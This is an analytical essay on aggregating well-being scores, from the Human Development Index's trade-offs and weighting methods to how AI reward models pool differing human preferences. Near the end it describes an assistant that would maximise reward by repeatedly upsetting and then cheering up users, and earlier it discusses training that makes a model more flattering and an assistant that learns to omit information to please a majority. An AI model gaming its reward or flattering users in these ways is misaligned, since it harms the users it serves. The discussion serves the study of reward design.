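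The current data support this. UNDP still uses the formula it introduced in 2010, and its slides from February 2026 show the same dimensions and indicators. But the income scale now starts at $100, and Benin's income is 38 times that. By the same calculation, a year of life in 2023 was worth about $360 in Nepal, or 7.7% of income, and about $5,900 in Kuwait, or 10.5%. Kuwait's figure is 16 times Nepal's, and its income is 12 times as high. Ghislandi and colleagues found a similar spread under the 2016 method, from 6.2% of income in Haiti to 9.3% in Austria. Rich countries still get a higher value, but the gaps are far smaller than 17,000 to 1.

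Income above $75,000 per person adds nothing to a country's HDI score, so beyond that point more income cannot make up for weaker health or schooling. Nine countries were above the cap in 2023, including Brunei. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) ranks Brunei 51 places lower on the HDI than on income. To reach the top ten, it will have to improve health and schooling.

### Does the price of a year matter?

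Rodríguez replied to the first round of criticism by denying that the HDI puts a value on life. He wrote that it measures capabilities, not happiness or social welfare. On this reading, the figure of 17,000 to 1 means only that extra income does very little for people's capabilities in rich countries and a great deal in poor ones. He also pointed out that the new formula hardly changed Sub-Saharan Africa's standing. The region's HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old.

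Ravallion, in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered Rodríguez that if trade-offs were a good reason to change the formula, they were also a fair test of its replacement. UNDP had abandoned the old formula because of how it handled trade-offs, letting a high score on one dimension fully make up for a low score on another. Ravallion added that the logarithm of income could not explain the whole effect, because the weight on longevity itself had fallen.

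Ravallion has the better argument here. Calling the HDI an index of capabilities doesn't change what raises it, so a government that wanted to climb the ranking would have the same incentives under either name. *The HDI 2010* (Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, 2011) attributes the index's popularity to its simplicity, which unintentionally raises another difficulty. Only the single figure is simple, and Ravallion thinks most users will not realise how little weight the new formula gives to longevity in poor countries.

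The economist Sudhir Anand objected to the new HDI formula on moral grounds. An extra year of life expectancy now adds more to a country's HDI if the country is rich and well educated, whereas under the old formula it added the same amount in every country. Anand thinks the change violates the principle that lives have equal value everywhere.

Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, defends the new formula by separating the question of how much a person gains from an extra year of life from the question of who should get help first. Most people would rather have the extra year with Italy's incomes and schools than with Zimbabwe's, so a good measure should record a larger gain in Italy. But Fleurbaey gives priority in helping to whoever is worse off, so a smaller gain in Zimbabwe can matter more than a larger gain in Italy. UNDP publishes a score for each country but no rule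 for weighing countries against each other, and he concedes that readers may mistake the list of scores for a judgement about whose lives matter.

Fleurbaey and Ponthiere (2022), in *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, go further and argue that the principle of equal value leads to contradictions. If every extra year adds the same amount to a life, whatever that year is like, then a year in Ghana at American living standards adds no more than one at Ghanaian standards. Yet a life should be better if one of its years is better and nothing else changes. They also consider two weaker versions of the principle, which avoid the contradiction but imply that it makes no difference how years of life are distributed among people.

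These arguments justify letting the value of a year of life depend on living standards. They do not show how strong that dependence should be, so they do not justify a value of 51 cents.

The same separation helps with AI replies, because one set of weights cannot be used to decide both what is good for a person and what is fair between people. The first includes how much autonomy makes up for less honesty in one person's conversation, and the second includes whether to improve replies for lonely users before replies for everyone else.

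### From the sum to the minimum

The old and new formulas belong to one family, the generalised means. Fleurbaey writes them with a single parameter, σ, called the elasticity of substitution, which controls how easily a high score makes up for a low one. With equal weights:

generalised mean = (average of each score^(1 − 1/σ))^(1 ÷ (1 − 1/σ))

The formula approaches the plain average as σ grows without limit, the geometric mean as σ approaches 1, and the lowest score as σ approaches 0. Economists interpret 1/σ as a measure of aversion to inequality between the scores.

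The trade-off rate shows what σ does. If a reply loses a little honesty, the autonomy needed to make up for each unit lost is:

(autonomy score ÷ honesty score)^(1/σ)

For the reassuring reply to the would-be founder, the ratio in brackets is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. The balanced reply's four scores are all 0.60, so its mean is 0.60 whatever σ is.

| σ | Formula | Autonomy needed per unit of honesty lost | Reassuring reply | Balanced reply |
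|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Plain average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | | 3 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 9 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 81 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Close to 0 | Lowest score | No amount is enough | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The order of the replies flips when σ is about 1.6. No one has touched the weights, which are equal in every row, so a debate that covers only weights misses half of what a developer has to decide. Fleurbaey makes this complaint about the debate over indices, and he would settle both the weights and σ by asking the population how they would trade one part of life for another. (The next section covers how to do that.)

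He favours a σ of 1 or less for human development. Money is no use to people who have no time to enjoy it, and a long life is worth little in severe poverty, so multiplying income and lifespan makes more sense than adding them. This argument depends on the goods interacting in this way, as honesty and autonomy do. It is harder to see why a reply's honesty should be less valuable because the reply says nothing about the user's family.

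### Trouble near zero

With σ at 1 or below, a single score of zero makes the whole mean zero, so all replies that score zero on honesty would tie, whether they are kind or cruel. Small differences between scores just above zero also change the mean too much. If the reassuring reply scored 0.01 on honesty, its geometric mean would be 0.29, and at 0.001 it would be 0.16. No grader can reliably tell those two levels of honesty apart, yet the geometric mean would nearly halve, while the plain average would change by about 0.002.

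Anand raised this problem with the new HDI. Fleurbaey replies that it is real but easy to exaggerate. If schooling and income both score 0.5, a small gain in health raises the geometric mean by less than three times the gain unless the health score is below 0.02. The plain average always rises by one third of the gain. He adds that some sensitivity is unavoidable, because a measure that gives priority to the weakest score must react strongly when that score is low.

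Fleurbaey's remedy is that, when σ is 1 or less, zero should mark a condition so bad that nothing else could make up for it. UNDP's minimum for life expectancy comes close to this, since no country in the twentieth century had a life expectancy below 20 years. Zero years of school falls short, because people who have never been to school can still lead rich lives. He suggests setting the zero for schooling below zero years, to allow for what children learn at home.

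UNDP's inequality-adjusted HDI lowers each HDI score according to how unequally people share in it. The inequality measure uses a geometric mean across people, which would be zero if anyone had no schooling. Many adults have none, so UNDP adds one year to everyone's figure. The size of this addition affects the measured loss from inequality. Suppose one person has eight years of school and another has none. Adding one year to each gives a loss of 40%, while adding a tenth of a year gives a loss of 78%.

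Fleurbaey also suggests taking the worst cases out of the average. A statistical office could report what share of people live below an acceptable level and compute the index for everyone else. An AI developer could likewise report how often a model's replies fall below some level of honesty and leave those replies out of the average.

### Better trade-offs, worse rankings

Ravallion accepted that scores should not be perfect substitutes, but he proposed using a different index, which the economist Satya Chakravarty had devised. It also gives more credit for improving a low score, but treats income like the other components instead of taking its logarithm.

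Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, finds that Chakravarty's indices clearly have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. Zambrano traces each fault to assumptions behind the formulas and shows how to build an index that avoids those assumptions, using the public's views about what the trade-offs should be. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* adds that the competing methods mostly agree on how to rank countries.

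A formula can therefore rank countries plausibly and still imply an absurd trade-off rate between components. Countries with long lives also tend to have high incomes and good schools, so many different formulas put them in roughly the same order. The trade-off rate matters when someone can raise one component by accepting less of another, as a government can when it chooses a policy. A developer who checks that a score ranks a set of existing replies correctly has tested only its ranking, not its trade-off rates, and training can produce replies unlike any in that set.

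Ghislandi and colleagues show that we can learn little about an index's formula from how it ranks countries. They propose a Human Life Indicator that leaves out income and schooling and takes the geometric mean of people's ages at death. Its correlation with the HDI across countries is 0.93. They list as advantages that the indicator involves no trade-offs and that mortality data contain fewer errors than income data. But leaving out income and schooling gives them a weight of zero except where they help people live longer. For example, a country's score would not fall if it closed its schools without affecting anyone's health.

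Averaging can also hide whether the same people are badly off in every dimension. Imagine a village of two people, where one scores 0.9 on both health and schooling and the other scores 0.1 on both. In a second village of two, one person scores 0.9 on health and 0.1 on schooling, and the other has the reverse. Both villages average 0.5 on each dimension, so a formula that averages each dimension first gives them the same score. UNDP acknowledges that its inequality-adjusted index has this weakness, and says that many countries lack the data to fix it, since one survey would have to cover every dimension for the same people.

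More data alone would not settle which village is worse, because the answer also depends on a value judgment. Fleurbaey shows that the first village ranks as worse only if avoiding inequality between people matters more than balance within each life. If balance matters more, the second village is worse, because neither person there has a balanced life. The same problem arises when a model's honesty and respect for autonomy are each averaged over a million conversations, because we can't tell from the averages whether the same users experience both kinds of failure.

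### Dashboards

If every formula for combining scores contains a disputable trade-off, one option is to report the scores separately. In 2009, a commission set up by the French president and led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended keeping measures of present well-being apart from measures of whether it can last. They compared merging the two to a car dial that adds the current speed to the fuel left in the tank. The OECD's Better Life Index, launched in 2011, showed each country's results on eleven topics and let website visitors combine them using their own weights.

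UNDP now publishes separate indices alongside its single score, the HDI. Its *Human Development Report 2026*, published on 1 December 2026, leads with the global HDI's rise of only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. It also introduces a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories and a pilot index of planetary hazards. Countries with low and very high HDIs score almost the same on the nature index, at 0.62 and 0.61. Combining the two measures would have hidden that they do not rise together.

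The nature index is itself a composite, so it too can hide differences between countries. UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* explains that people in poorer countries live closer to nature and their economies do less damage to it, while richer countries protect more habitat and give city dwellers more open space. Two nearly equal scores stand for quite different situations, which a reader can see only by looking at the components. Replacing a single score with a dashboard of composites leaves the same problem within each composite.

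Dashboards also give up the public attention that Haq wanted. With a single index, newspapers can report that progress has slowed to a fifth of its earlier rate, but they would struggle to make a headline out of a page of tables. When some indicators rise and others fall, a dashboard doesn't show whether well-being improved overall, so a minister can point to whichever indicator improved. Anyone choosing between two policies must still weigh the indicators against each other, and may do so without disclosing the weights. With a published formula, Ravallion could at least calculate the price it implied for a year of life and object to it.

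## Whose weights should the score use?

Publishing a formula lets people object to its weights, but someone still has to choose them, and the choice can decide the result. In 1987 researchers ranked 329 American cities by climate, health, security and economic performance. Depending on the weights they gave each factor, 134 cities could come first, 150 could come last, and 59 could do either.

Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, cite this case in a survey of eight ways to set weights. Some methods take the weights from data about how people live, which raises the philosopher David Hume's objection that facts about what is cannot settle what ought to be. Other methods start from somebody's view of a good life, so they may score people by values those people do not share.

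### Weights from convention, experts, data and prices

Most indices use equal or arbitrary weights. Researchers defend equal weights as simple, or say they have no reliable basis for choosing others. But equal weights are not neutral. In the business plan example, they favour the reply that hides the flaw.

A developer could ask experts to set the weights instead, usually by giving each one a budget of points to divide among the dimensions. The result depends on who counts as an expert, and even a well-chosen panel may weigh the dimensions differently from the people being scored. The experts' weights may also end up close to equal. When two economists asked development researchers around the world to weight the parts of the Human Development Index, the average answer was statistically indistinguishable from equal weights.

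Statistical methods derive weights from patterns in the scores. The most common, principal component analysis, finds the combination of scores that accounts for most of the variation between cases. It gives little weight to a score that is weakly correlated with the others, although that may be the reason to measure it separately. It does worse with the two replies to the would-be founder, where it gives honesty a negative weight because honesty falls as the other three scores rise.

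Another method gives each case the weights that give it the highest score, so nobody can complain of unfair treatment. The reassuring reply could then score 0.9 with no weight on honesty, while the balanced reply would score 0.6 under any weights.

Prices work better as weights where markets exist. Economists can estimate how much income people would give up for a longer life, or how much an extra year of school adds to earnings, but nobody has a comparable price for a candid answer. Decancq and Lugo also quote James Foster and Amartya Sen's warning that prices are a poor guide to well-being because they aren't meant for comparing it.

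### Asking people what they would trade

The remaining option is to ask the people whose lives the index describes. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) listed 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, and surveyed Americans online about them. Their main analysis excludes anyone who finished in under eight minutes, which leaves 4,608 people.

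Each question described two options that would affect the next four years of the person's life. The options differed only in two, three, four or six aspects that a computer picked at random. One option might offer "somewhat higher" health and the other "much higher" financial security. People said which option they preferred and how strongly, on a six-point scale. Each person answered eleven of these questions, and five others in which they voted on a national policy that would affect everyone.

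The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each aspect affected people's choices. A weight of 0.46 means that the average answer moves by 46% of the scale when an aspect switches from "much higher" under one option to "much higher" under the other.

| Aspect | Own life | National policy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of oneself and one's family | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Health | 0.42 | 0.29 |
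| Being a good, moral person | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Quality of family relationships | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Financial security | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Having options and the freedom to choose | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Freedom from being lied to or deceived | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Not being lonely | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Social status | −0.06 | not asked |

People valued happiness and life satisfaction, which governments most often measure, but they also valued several things that governments seldom ask about. They ranked some aspects of well-being differently when voting on behalf of everyone than when choosing for themselves. Of the 108 aspects that appeared in both kinds of question, freedom from deception rose from 23rd place to 5th when people voted for everyone, and freedom to choose rose from 9th to 1st.

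Three of these aspects roughly match values in the business plan example, so we can try the weights on the two replies. The reassuring reply is 0.3 ahead on both autonomy and relationships, which adds 0.3 × (0.32 + 0.37), or about 0.21, to its relative score. It is 0.5 behind on honesty, which lowers its relative score by 0.5 × 0.28, or 0.14. It therefore scores higher even if attention has no weight, and it also scores higher with the policy weights, so replacing a developer's weights with the public's does not put the more honest reply ahead.

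The survey asked people to weigh modest changes to their lives with everything else held equal, and its method assumes that such changes do not interact. It did not cover a situation like the founder's, where a hidden fatal flaw is a large change and honesty and autonomy interact.

People may also misreport what they want. Benjamin and colleagues call the assumption that stated preferences are unbiased "surely wrong". Other research suggests that people care a good deal about status, so the researchers suspect it came near the bottom because people reported the preferences they would like to have. Such answers could be an advantage for an AI developer, because someone who enjoys flattery in the moment may still say, on reflection, that they would rather hear the truth. *Incorporating people's values in development*, a working paper from the think tank ODI, also warns that the six methods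 it describes for eliciting weights may give different results.

In *What Do People Want?*, a newer survey, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected over half a million choices from 896 people about 126 aspects. Participants rated their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between changes of a few points. Family, money and health again ranked highest. Trade-off rates varied widely from person to person but hardly at all between demographic groups, so a developer could not capture the differences by using separate weights for the young and the old.

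### Equivalent income and adapted preferences

Marc Fleurbaey, who defended the new Human Development Index formula, developed a way to compare people without giving them all the same weights. It sets a reference level, such as good health, for each aspect of life other than income. Each person then says what income, at those reference levels, would be as good for them as their present life. That figure is their equivalent income.

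Suppose Ana and Ben each earn $40,000 and have the same chronic back pain. To live without the pain, Ana would accept an income as low as $30,000, and Ben would accept no less than $38,000. These amounts are their equivalent incomes, so Ana counts as worse off because the pain matters more to her. If a person prefers one possible life to another, the preferred life always has the higher equivalent income.

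Someone other than the people being scored still has to choose the reference level. If it were back pain instead of good health, Ana and Ben would both have an equivalent income of $40,000 and would count as equally well off. Good health is a natural reference, but a natural level of attention or autonomy is harder to name. Decancq and Lugo mention a study by Fleurbaey and Guillaume Gaulier that uses equivalent incomes to compare countries' living standards, adjusting for the risk of unemployment, healthy life expectancy and the make-up of households.

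A deeper problem is that people adapt to what they have. Sen and Martha Nussbaum both argue that people who have been deprived for years may learn to want little, so their preferences can hide how badly off they are. Equivalent income is unaffected by one form of adaptation. If Ana becomes cheerful about her pain but would still give up $10,000 to be rid of it, her life satisfaction rises but her equivalent income stays at $30,000. This is a reason to prefer equivalent income to a method that derives weights from what makes people report being satisfied. But if Ana stops wanting good health, her equivalent income rises to $40,000 even though her back is no better.

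The 2025 survey gives some evidence about how common it is for people to stop wanting what they lack. For aspects that are hard to improve, such as health, Benjamin and colleagues found that people with lower levels tended to value another point more. If people generally adapted, those with lower levels would tend to value another point less. This finding does not rule out adaptation in particular cases, and someone who has adapted may also rate their current level too high.

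Training AI on people's ratings could reinforce preferences they formed by adapting to earlier models. A person who gets used to praise from an assistant may start to find ordinary candour harsh and rate it lower. Training the next model on those ratings would make it more flattering, which would strengthen the person's taste for praise.

### How a reward model combines people who differ

Developers seldom run a survey of trade-offs. They fit one reward model to many people's choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

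probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The formula assumes that everyone shares the same underlying scores and that disagreement is noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people's scores differ and the model has no information about who made each choice, the fitted scores rank replies by Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons that a reply wins against the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average welfare.

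Suppose 60% of users value a comforting reply at 1 and a candid one at 0.9, while the other 40% value comfort at 0 and candour at 1. Average welfare strongly favours candour:

comfort: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60

candour: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94

If everyone picks the reply they value more, comfort wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model then scores comfort about 0.41 higher, because the formula turns that gap into a 60% chance of winning. GRPO would then reinforce comfort, even though the majority would lose only 0.1 by switching to candour and the minority would gain 1.

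Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' ratings. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The assistant learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need them.

With only two replies, the Borda count gives the same result as majority rule. Adding a poor reply can change the winner, as it could when the voters were values instead of people. For example, the developer might add a curt reply that the 60% value at 0.5 and the 40% value at 0.1.

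| | Comfort | Candour | Curt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the 60% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Value to the 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average welfare | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Candour now comes first, because everyone prefers it to the curt reply, while 40% of people like comfort even less than the curt reply. The 60% majority could reverse this by pretending to prefer the curt reply to the candid one. Candour's share would then fall to 40%, and comfort would win again. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting, and the same is true when people rate AI replies.

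Standard preference learning ranks replies by average welfare in some cases, for instance when people's disagreement about each reply is independent and follows the same well-behaved distribution. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the two groups differ by 1 on comfort but by only 0.1 on candour.

### What more comparisons cannot fix

Collecting more choices of the same kind would not solve the problem. If the 60% valued candour at 0 instead of 0.9, candour's average welfare would be 0.40 and comfort would be the better reply, but everyone would still make the same choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, when people always pick what they value more, no method can reliably recover average welfare from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

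Real people are less consistent, which helps show how strong their preferences are. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that people choose almost at random between replies they value nearly equally, and more reliably when the gap is large. In the example, comfort wins only if the 60% pick it more than five times out of six. But consistency is an imperfect measure of strength, since a passenger who slightly prefers window seats may choose one on every flight.

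Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare that a training method delivers. If people choose a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. The proof uses a small group that cares intensely about one reply and a large group that mildly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, choices split evenly between any two replies, so nobody can tell from the data which reply the small group needs.

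If training can change the model freely, the worst case for standard preference learning is between 2.5 and about 6.4. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which can make the worst case far higher. Most of the comparisons may involve replies the model seldom writes, which leaves the scores of its usual replies inaccurate.

An alternative called Nash learning doesn't give each reply a single score. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the limit. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion never exceeds the minimum of 2.5, even with the limit in place. This guarantee bounds the worst case, but the method can still be wrong. In the example above, if people choose consistently, Nash learning picks comfort with or without the curt reply, because comfort beats each of the others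 by 60% to 40%.

A reward model can also estimate how much people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to give each reply a range of scores instead of one, using a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%. The true range is 0 to 1 for the comforting reply and 0.9 to 1 for the candid one, so this method would favour the candid reply. It would also let a small group with extreme views block a reply that nearly everyone else values.

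### One set of weights for two founders

Suppose two founders with the same flawed plan disagree about honesty. One gives it the same weight as each of the other three values, and the other gives it three times as much. If each founder's weights add up to 1, they score the replies as follows:

| | Reassuring | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weights founder | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Honesty-first founder | 0.50 | 0.60 |
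| Average of their weights | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Averaging the two founders' weights produces a tie between the replies, which matches neither founder's view. Any other single set of weights either ties the replies or ranks them as one founder does. The disagreement would not matter if the model could write a reply that was better than both on every measure.

Even a compromise needs more information than pooled choices provide. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that one reward model may fail to fit a mixed population even when the same kind of model fits each person in it. It also shows that only a weighted sum of people's rewards, plus a constant, always gives the same best policy whichever of the rewards consistent with the data a developer uses. Comparisons can reveal the gaps between a person's scores but not how high those scores are. In the comfort example, adding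 1 to both of the minority's scores leaves every choice unchanged, and candour still leads by 0.34 on average. But a rule that judged each reply by its least satisfied group would switch from candour to comfort.

A developer could instead give each founder a reply that suits their own weights, or let users set the weights (the section on keeping values separate in training covers how). This would raise the average score from 0.60 to 0.65. But the equal-weights founder would get the reply that hides the flaw, because they accepted a low weight on honesty without knowing it would lead to that reply.

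## What can a single reward express?

Using a weighted sum assumes that some set of weights can express what people want, whoever chooses them. Reinforcement learning often relies on a broader assumption, that any goal can be expressed as one number to maximise. Researchers have worked out when each assumption holds. A weighted sum is only one kind of single reward, and other kinds can express some goals that no weighted sum can.

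### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. "Expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) tried to determine exactly what the hypothesis requires of a goal.

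Sutton later co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which makes the bolder claim that intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill, can arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. For example, an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects might learn to understand tides, build tools and persuade people to help. The paper also describes single rewards as very general, able to represent weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk, although its argument doesn't depend on every goal fitting into one number. Silver and colleagues regard methods built for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

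Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that methods for handling lists of rewards are the more general ones, because a single reward is a list with one entry. They also argue that a weighted sum cannot produce some good compromises, and that an agent that has only ever received the total cannot adapt quickly when the weights change. Animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, even if evolution selects for reproduction alone. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023), a short summary of the reply, adds the safety objection that the pebble collector resembles the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that does enormous damage in pursuit of one trivial goal.

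Vamplew and colleagues are right that a list of rewards is more general than a single reward, but this doesn't show that any particular goal needs a list. Their point about compromises is more specific, and a small example can test it.

### Which compromises a weighted sum can reach

Suppose people who have just moved to a new city ask an AI model how to spend their evenings, and the model can behave in three ways. Graders score each behavior for autonomy and relationships. The reward gives autonomy a weight of w and relationships a weight of 1 − w.

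| Behaviour | What the assistant does | Autonomy | Relationships | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Lists options but never mentions meeting people | 1 | 0 | w |
| Insistent | Picks a club and presses the user to join | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Moderate | Recommends a club but accepts a refusal | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

None of the three dominates another, so all of them are on the Pareto front. But at least one of the two weights must be 0.5 or more, so either Hands-off or Insistent always scores at least 0.5. Moderate always scores 0.45, so no pair of weights selects it. If Moderate had scored 0.55 on both values, it would have won whenever w was between 0.45 and 0.55. On a graph, the point (0.45, 0.45) lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Vamplew and colleagues point out that weighted sums never select solutions in such dents.

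If every weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is on the Pareto front, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that this is a classical result.

In the example so far, the model always behaves the same way, but language models choose their replies partly at random. A model that is Hands-off half the time and Insistent half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than Moderate on both values. If only averages matter, Moderate is no longer on the front, and nothing is lost when a weighted sum doesn't select it.

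In general, a weighted sum can reach every point on the Pareto front of average outcomes if the model can randomise between policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the set of averages that policies can achieve as a shape with flat sides and no dents. Each corner comes from a policy that never randomises, and mixtures of those policies fill in the rest. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) finds the same relationship between fixed and randomised policies when a decision-maker trades performance against fairness. Every point on the front of such a shape has the highest weighted sum for some set of weights. The usual objection that weighted sums miss points in dents therefore applies only to a model that has to behave in one fixed way.

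However, a point that a reward can reach may only tie for the highest score. With equal weights, Hands-off, Insistent and every mixture of the two score 0.5, so the reward gives a model no reason to keep to an even mixture. With w at 0.51, a model scores highest by always being Hands-off.

### Utility of the average, or average of the utilities

If a thousand newcomers use the model that mixes evenly, about 500 get full control over their evenings but no help meeting anyone. The other 500 get company but no control over their evenings. The average is (0.5, 0.5), an outcome that no user has.

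Whether this matters depends on when the scores become one number. A utility function is a rule that turns a list of scores into an overall value. Suppose the rule is to take the lowest score, because too little of either value spoils a person's evenings. A developer can apply it to the average outcome or to each person's outcome before averaging:

utility of the average: lowest of (0.5, 0.5) = 0.5

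average of the utilities: ½ × lowest of (1, 0) + ½ × lowest of (0, 1) = 0

Moderate scores 0.45 whether utility applies to the average or to each person, since everyone has the same outcome. This is lower than the mixture's score when utility applies to the average, but much higher when it applies to each person.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give an example suited to each method. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about its average speed and power use, so it can apply its utility function to the averages. A patient goes through a treatment once and cares about how it might turn out for them, not about the average patient. Researchers call the company's method "scalarised expected returns" and the patient's "expected scalarised returns". *AETDICE* (2026) explains that the distinction disappears for weighted sums because adding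 first and averaging first give the same result. With any curved rule, the order can change which policy is best.

As in the patient example, a measure of flourishing should combine the dimensions for each person before averaging across people. A newcomer who spends every evening alone does not benefit from a stranger's busy social life. Averaging each dimension across people first repeats the mistake that made the two villages look equally well off in the discussion of development indices.

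Applying utility to averages makes more sense when each channel stands for a different group of people. Fairness researchers use functions that give extra weight to whichever group is doing worst, as Vamplew and colleagues describe in their overview of multi-objective methods. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that under such functions some randomised policy always does at least as well as the best fixed one. A coin toss gives two groups a fair chance at something they both need and only one can have, but a coin toss between a person's autonomy and their friendships leaves that person without one of them. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front* shows that whenever a score of averages rises with every value, at least one best policy mixes no more fixed behaviours than there are values. For a score covering four values, the best policy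 could be to give each user one of four lopsided styles at random.

### One person, many conversations

Most people use an assistant more than once, so extremes could balance out for each person. Suppose the model picks Hands-off or Insistent at random each time, and each person's utility is the lower of their two average scores. After two conversations, half the users have had the same behaviour twice and have a utility of 0. The rest have had one of each and have a utility of 0.5, so the average is 0.25. The average rises to about 0.38 after ten conversations and takes about 64 to exceed Moderate's 0.45. A model that remembered each user and alternated between the two behaviours would reach 0.5 after two conversations.

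Balancing out over time works only if the user can later make up for what went wrong. Some harms happen all at once, such as a founder quitting a job because the assistant hid a flaw. Others, such as dependence on the assistant, may build up over months.

Mertens and colleagues illustrate the conflict with three workers who share three tasks with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. The most skilled worker absorbs 25% of a task's toxicity, the next 40%, and the least skilled 80%. In the model, harm rises fastest at a dose of about 25 for a single day and about 400 for a 30-day total. Giving the worst task to the most skilled worker every day keeps that worker's daily dose at 17.5, but the monthly total reaches 525. If the second worker alternates with the first on that task, the total is spread between them, but the second worker receives 28 on each day they do it.

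Planning for single days, for a month's total or for long-run averages produces different schedules, and planning for all three together produces yet another. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods each handle one timescale, although real problems can involve several at once. A utility function for flourishing also has to cover several timescales, including both the effect of a single conversation on someone and the cumulative effect of a year of conversations.

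### What a goal must satisfy

All this requires a reward that isn't a weighted sum, which raises the question of when a suitable reward exists. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories, where a history is everything an agent observed and did, in order. Because chance affects what happens, the preferences also cover gambles between histories. They consider a reward for each step and a discount, which is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces how much later rewards count. They prove that a reward and discount can rank every gamble correctly by its expected total if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

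1. Completeness: any two gambles are comparable.
2. Transitivity: the ranking contains no cycles.
3. Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble between A and C is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor γ. This factor lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on the step but not on the histories.

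A computer can check the proof. The first two conditions are the familiar ones for ranking options with a number, and the next two extend this ranking to gambles.

The two ways of using a utility function differ on independence. Under the rule that takes the lowest average score, Moderate scores 0.45 and Hands-off scores 0. When each is mixed half and half with Insistent, the Hands-off mixture averages (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.5, while the Moderate mixture averages (0.225, 0.725) and scores 0.225. Independence forbids this reversal, so no single reward can represent the rule. Averaging each person's lowest score passes this test, because the Moderate mixture still scores higher, at 0.225 compared with 0.

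Bowling and colleagues find the same kind of reversal in goals that maximise one average while keeping another above a minimum. A fair lottery between groups can also be better than giving the prize to either group for certain, which breaks independence. Goals about averages over a population are therefore hard to express as a single reward. A goal that adds up how well each person's life goes avoids this particular problem.

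### How much of the history the reward can see

Meeting the first four conditions is enough to give every complete history a value. A developer can then reward each step by how much it changes that value:

reward for a step = value of the history with the step − value of the history without it

These rewards add up to the value of the whole history, so a fall in value must subtract as much as an equal rise adds. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a runner who is rewarded for every improvement on the previous day's time but not penalized for slowing down. The runner can get the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. Likewise, an assistant rewarded for every rise in a user's mood but not penalized for falls would get the most reward by repeatedly upsetting the user and then cheering them up.

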